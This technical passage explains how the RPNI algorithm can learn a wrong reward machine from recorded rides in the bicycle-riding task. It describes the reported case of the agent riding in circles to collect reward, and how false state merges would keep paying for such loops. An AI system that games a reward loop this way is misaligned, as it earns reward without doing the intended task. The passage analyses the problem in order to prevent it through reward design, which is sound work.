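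In the first recorded ride, the bicycle goes straight towards the goal for 200 metres, which gives ten c's with a reward of 1 each. In the second, it gets closer once, drifts away once and falls over, which gives the sequence c, f with rewards 1 and 0.

RPNI merges all the states along the straight ride, which is correct because the next c at each of them is new progress. The state after f has no recorded future, so RPNI merges it with the others too. That merge is false, because the next c would only recover lost progress. The resulting machine has one state, which gives 1 for every c and 0 for every f. Like the original bicycle reward, it rewards riding towards the goal and does not penalize riding away.

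A third ride of c, f, c, with rewards 1, 0, 0, forces RPNI to add a second state for a bicycle that has 20 metres to regain. A fourth ride might drift away twice before the bicycle falls, giving c, f, f with rewards 1, 0, 0. Its last state again has no recorded steps after it, and RPNI would merge it with the start. Every lap of f, f, c, c would then earn 2. If RPNI merged that state with the second one instead, each lap would still earn 1.

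In the circles that Randløv and Alstrøm observed, the bicycle moved between 40 and 100 metres towards the goal and back, which is two to five of these 20-metre steps each way. The two-state machine would reward all of these circles on every lap. To reward none of them, a machine needs six states, one for each number of lost steps from zero to five. The traces must also be long enough to tell those states apart. To distinguish four lost steps from five, a trace needs five c's in a row, because the first four earn nothing in either case.

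The designer can avoid this by changing the reward so that every c gives 1 and every f gives −1. The rewards on a circle then add up to zero before discounting, and the correct machine has only one state. RPNI can learn this machine from a single ride that contains both events, and it can't make a false merge because the task has no separate stages to merge.
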